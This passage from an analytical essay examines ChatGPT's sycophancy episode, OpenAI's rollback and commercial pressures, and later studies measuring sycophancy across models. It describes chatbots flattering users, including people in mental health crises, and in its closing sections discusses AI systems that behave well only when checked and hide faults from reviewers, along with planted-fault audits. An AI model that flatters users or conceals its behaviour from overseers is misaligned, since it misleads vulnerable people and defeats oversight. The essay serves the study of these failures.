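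However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, known as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoying in this way, and GG was one of them. If OpenAI had gone back further, it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Facebook could change the weight on one emoji and leave the rest of its formula alone, but OpenAI had to accept or reject each version as a whole.

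The first signs had come in March, when Altman received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI replaced the default model with the less validating GPT-5 in August. Measured from those emails, as it would be for a feed, the correction took about five months, the same as Facebook's quickest. It took four days if the fault was one bad update rather than the tendency behind several updates.

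During that period some people were spending hours a day with the chatbot. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. This count can't establish how many of these people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI's analysis after GPT-5's release found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, but it didn't compare them with people who didn't use ChatGPT.

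OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, the remedy that platforms used against clickbait. That remedy works if people tire of flattery, but the trial of HH had already found more people returning daily, and some of those in the most trouble returned constantly. In its longer account, the company made a more promising commitment to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trials with users went well. Under that rule, the tone team's objection might have stopped HH.

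Commercial pressure returned within months. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. That month, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that OpenAI made the model more sycophantic in response. Letting people choose a "friendly" or "candid" personality also isn't the same as flattering everyone. But the goal of raising daily users resembles the one that had made Facebook's repairs so difficult.

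### Sycophancy since the withdrawal

Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found in tests that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Researchers comparing models from many companies still find sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. Each message came from someone leaning towards one choice in a task, such as how to invest money. All the models gave more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. This tendency has increased slightly since 2024, though the increase could easily be due to chance. The industry seems to have avoided another failure as blatant as HH without removing the milder tendency.

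That tendency may do less damage than people fear. The same paper reports an experiment in which 1,500 participants made decisions with or without a chatbot's advice. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them, yet its advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. More than 80% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted that it would push them apart. A version made more sycophantic lost most of this benefit, but it didn't leave people significantly further apart than those who had no advice. Participants rated that version slightly less useful.

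This conflicts with OpenAI's trial, where people liked the flattering version. The difference may be that Conlon and Schwardmann gave people short, defined tasks, some with correct answers, while ChatGPT's users were also discussing their own ideas and troubles. The experiment offers little reassurance about someone who talks to a chatbot for hours about a delusion. Conlon and Schwardmann also think companies may have already set sycophancy near the level users like best. If so, market pressure corrects sycophancy that irritates users but leaves the amount they enjoy, whether or not it is good for them.

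The fault can also come back in a new model. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested three generations of Google's Gemini models and found that the mean sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell back to 1.48 in 3.0. The rise in 2.5 was modest. In random pairs of responses, one from 2.0 and one from 2.5, the 2.5 response would be more sycophantic only 19 percentage points more often than the 2.0 response.

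All these figures depend on how researchers access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested models on the same 1,000 posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, through both the chat website and the programming interface that developers use. Social sycophancy differed between the two. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models through programming interfaces, so ordinary users may encounter more or less sycophancy than their comparison found.

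### Faults that a feed can't hide

ChatGPT's flattery was at least visible in its answers. Iteration is hardest when a system behaves well whenever someone is checking, and Facebook and YouTube never had to correct a ranking formula that did this. The history of feeds would look the same whether or not advanced AI systems turn out to hide their faults, so it can't help anyone judge whether they will, however many corrections it includes.

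The record includes a human example of hiding behavior from reviewers. A popular site showed its advertisements only to visitors arriving from Facebook, but anyone could see them by following the link from Facebook. A system that could work out which visitors were reviewers would be much harder to catch.

The record also provides little evidence about the chance of a failure that leaves no second attempt. None of the twelve corrections compared earlier followed such a failure. They are not a random sample of AI faults, because a badly ordered feed could hardly have stopped Facebook from changing its formula the next day. Even in a random sample, twelve cases without such a failure would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a risk of up to 22% per fault.

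The record on feeds is much more informative for AI systems that people can inspect and replace. It gives good reason to expect that staff will notice many faults early, and that a fault which improves a company's main metric may then survive for months or years. The GPT-4o case fits both expectations, and it happened at a company whose business is not advertising-funded feeds. Developers could address this problem without understanding models any better, by giving safety staff the power to block a launch or by judging a repair by a measure other than the one it is meant to fix. Neither step would reveal a fault that the model concealed. To learn more about concealed faults, developers could plant a known fault in a model and see whether a separate team can find it without being told what it is.
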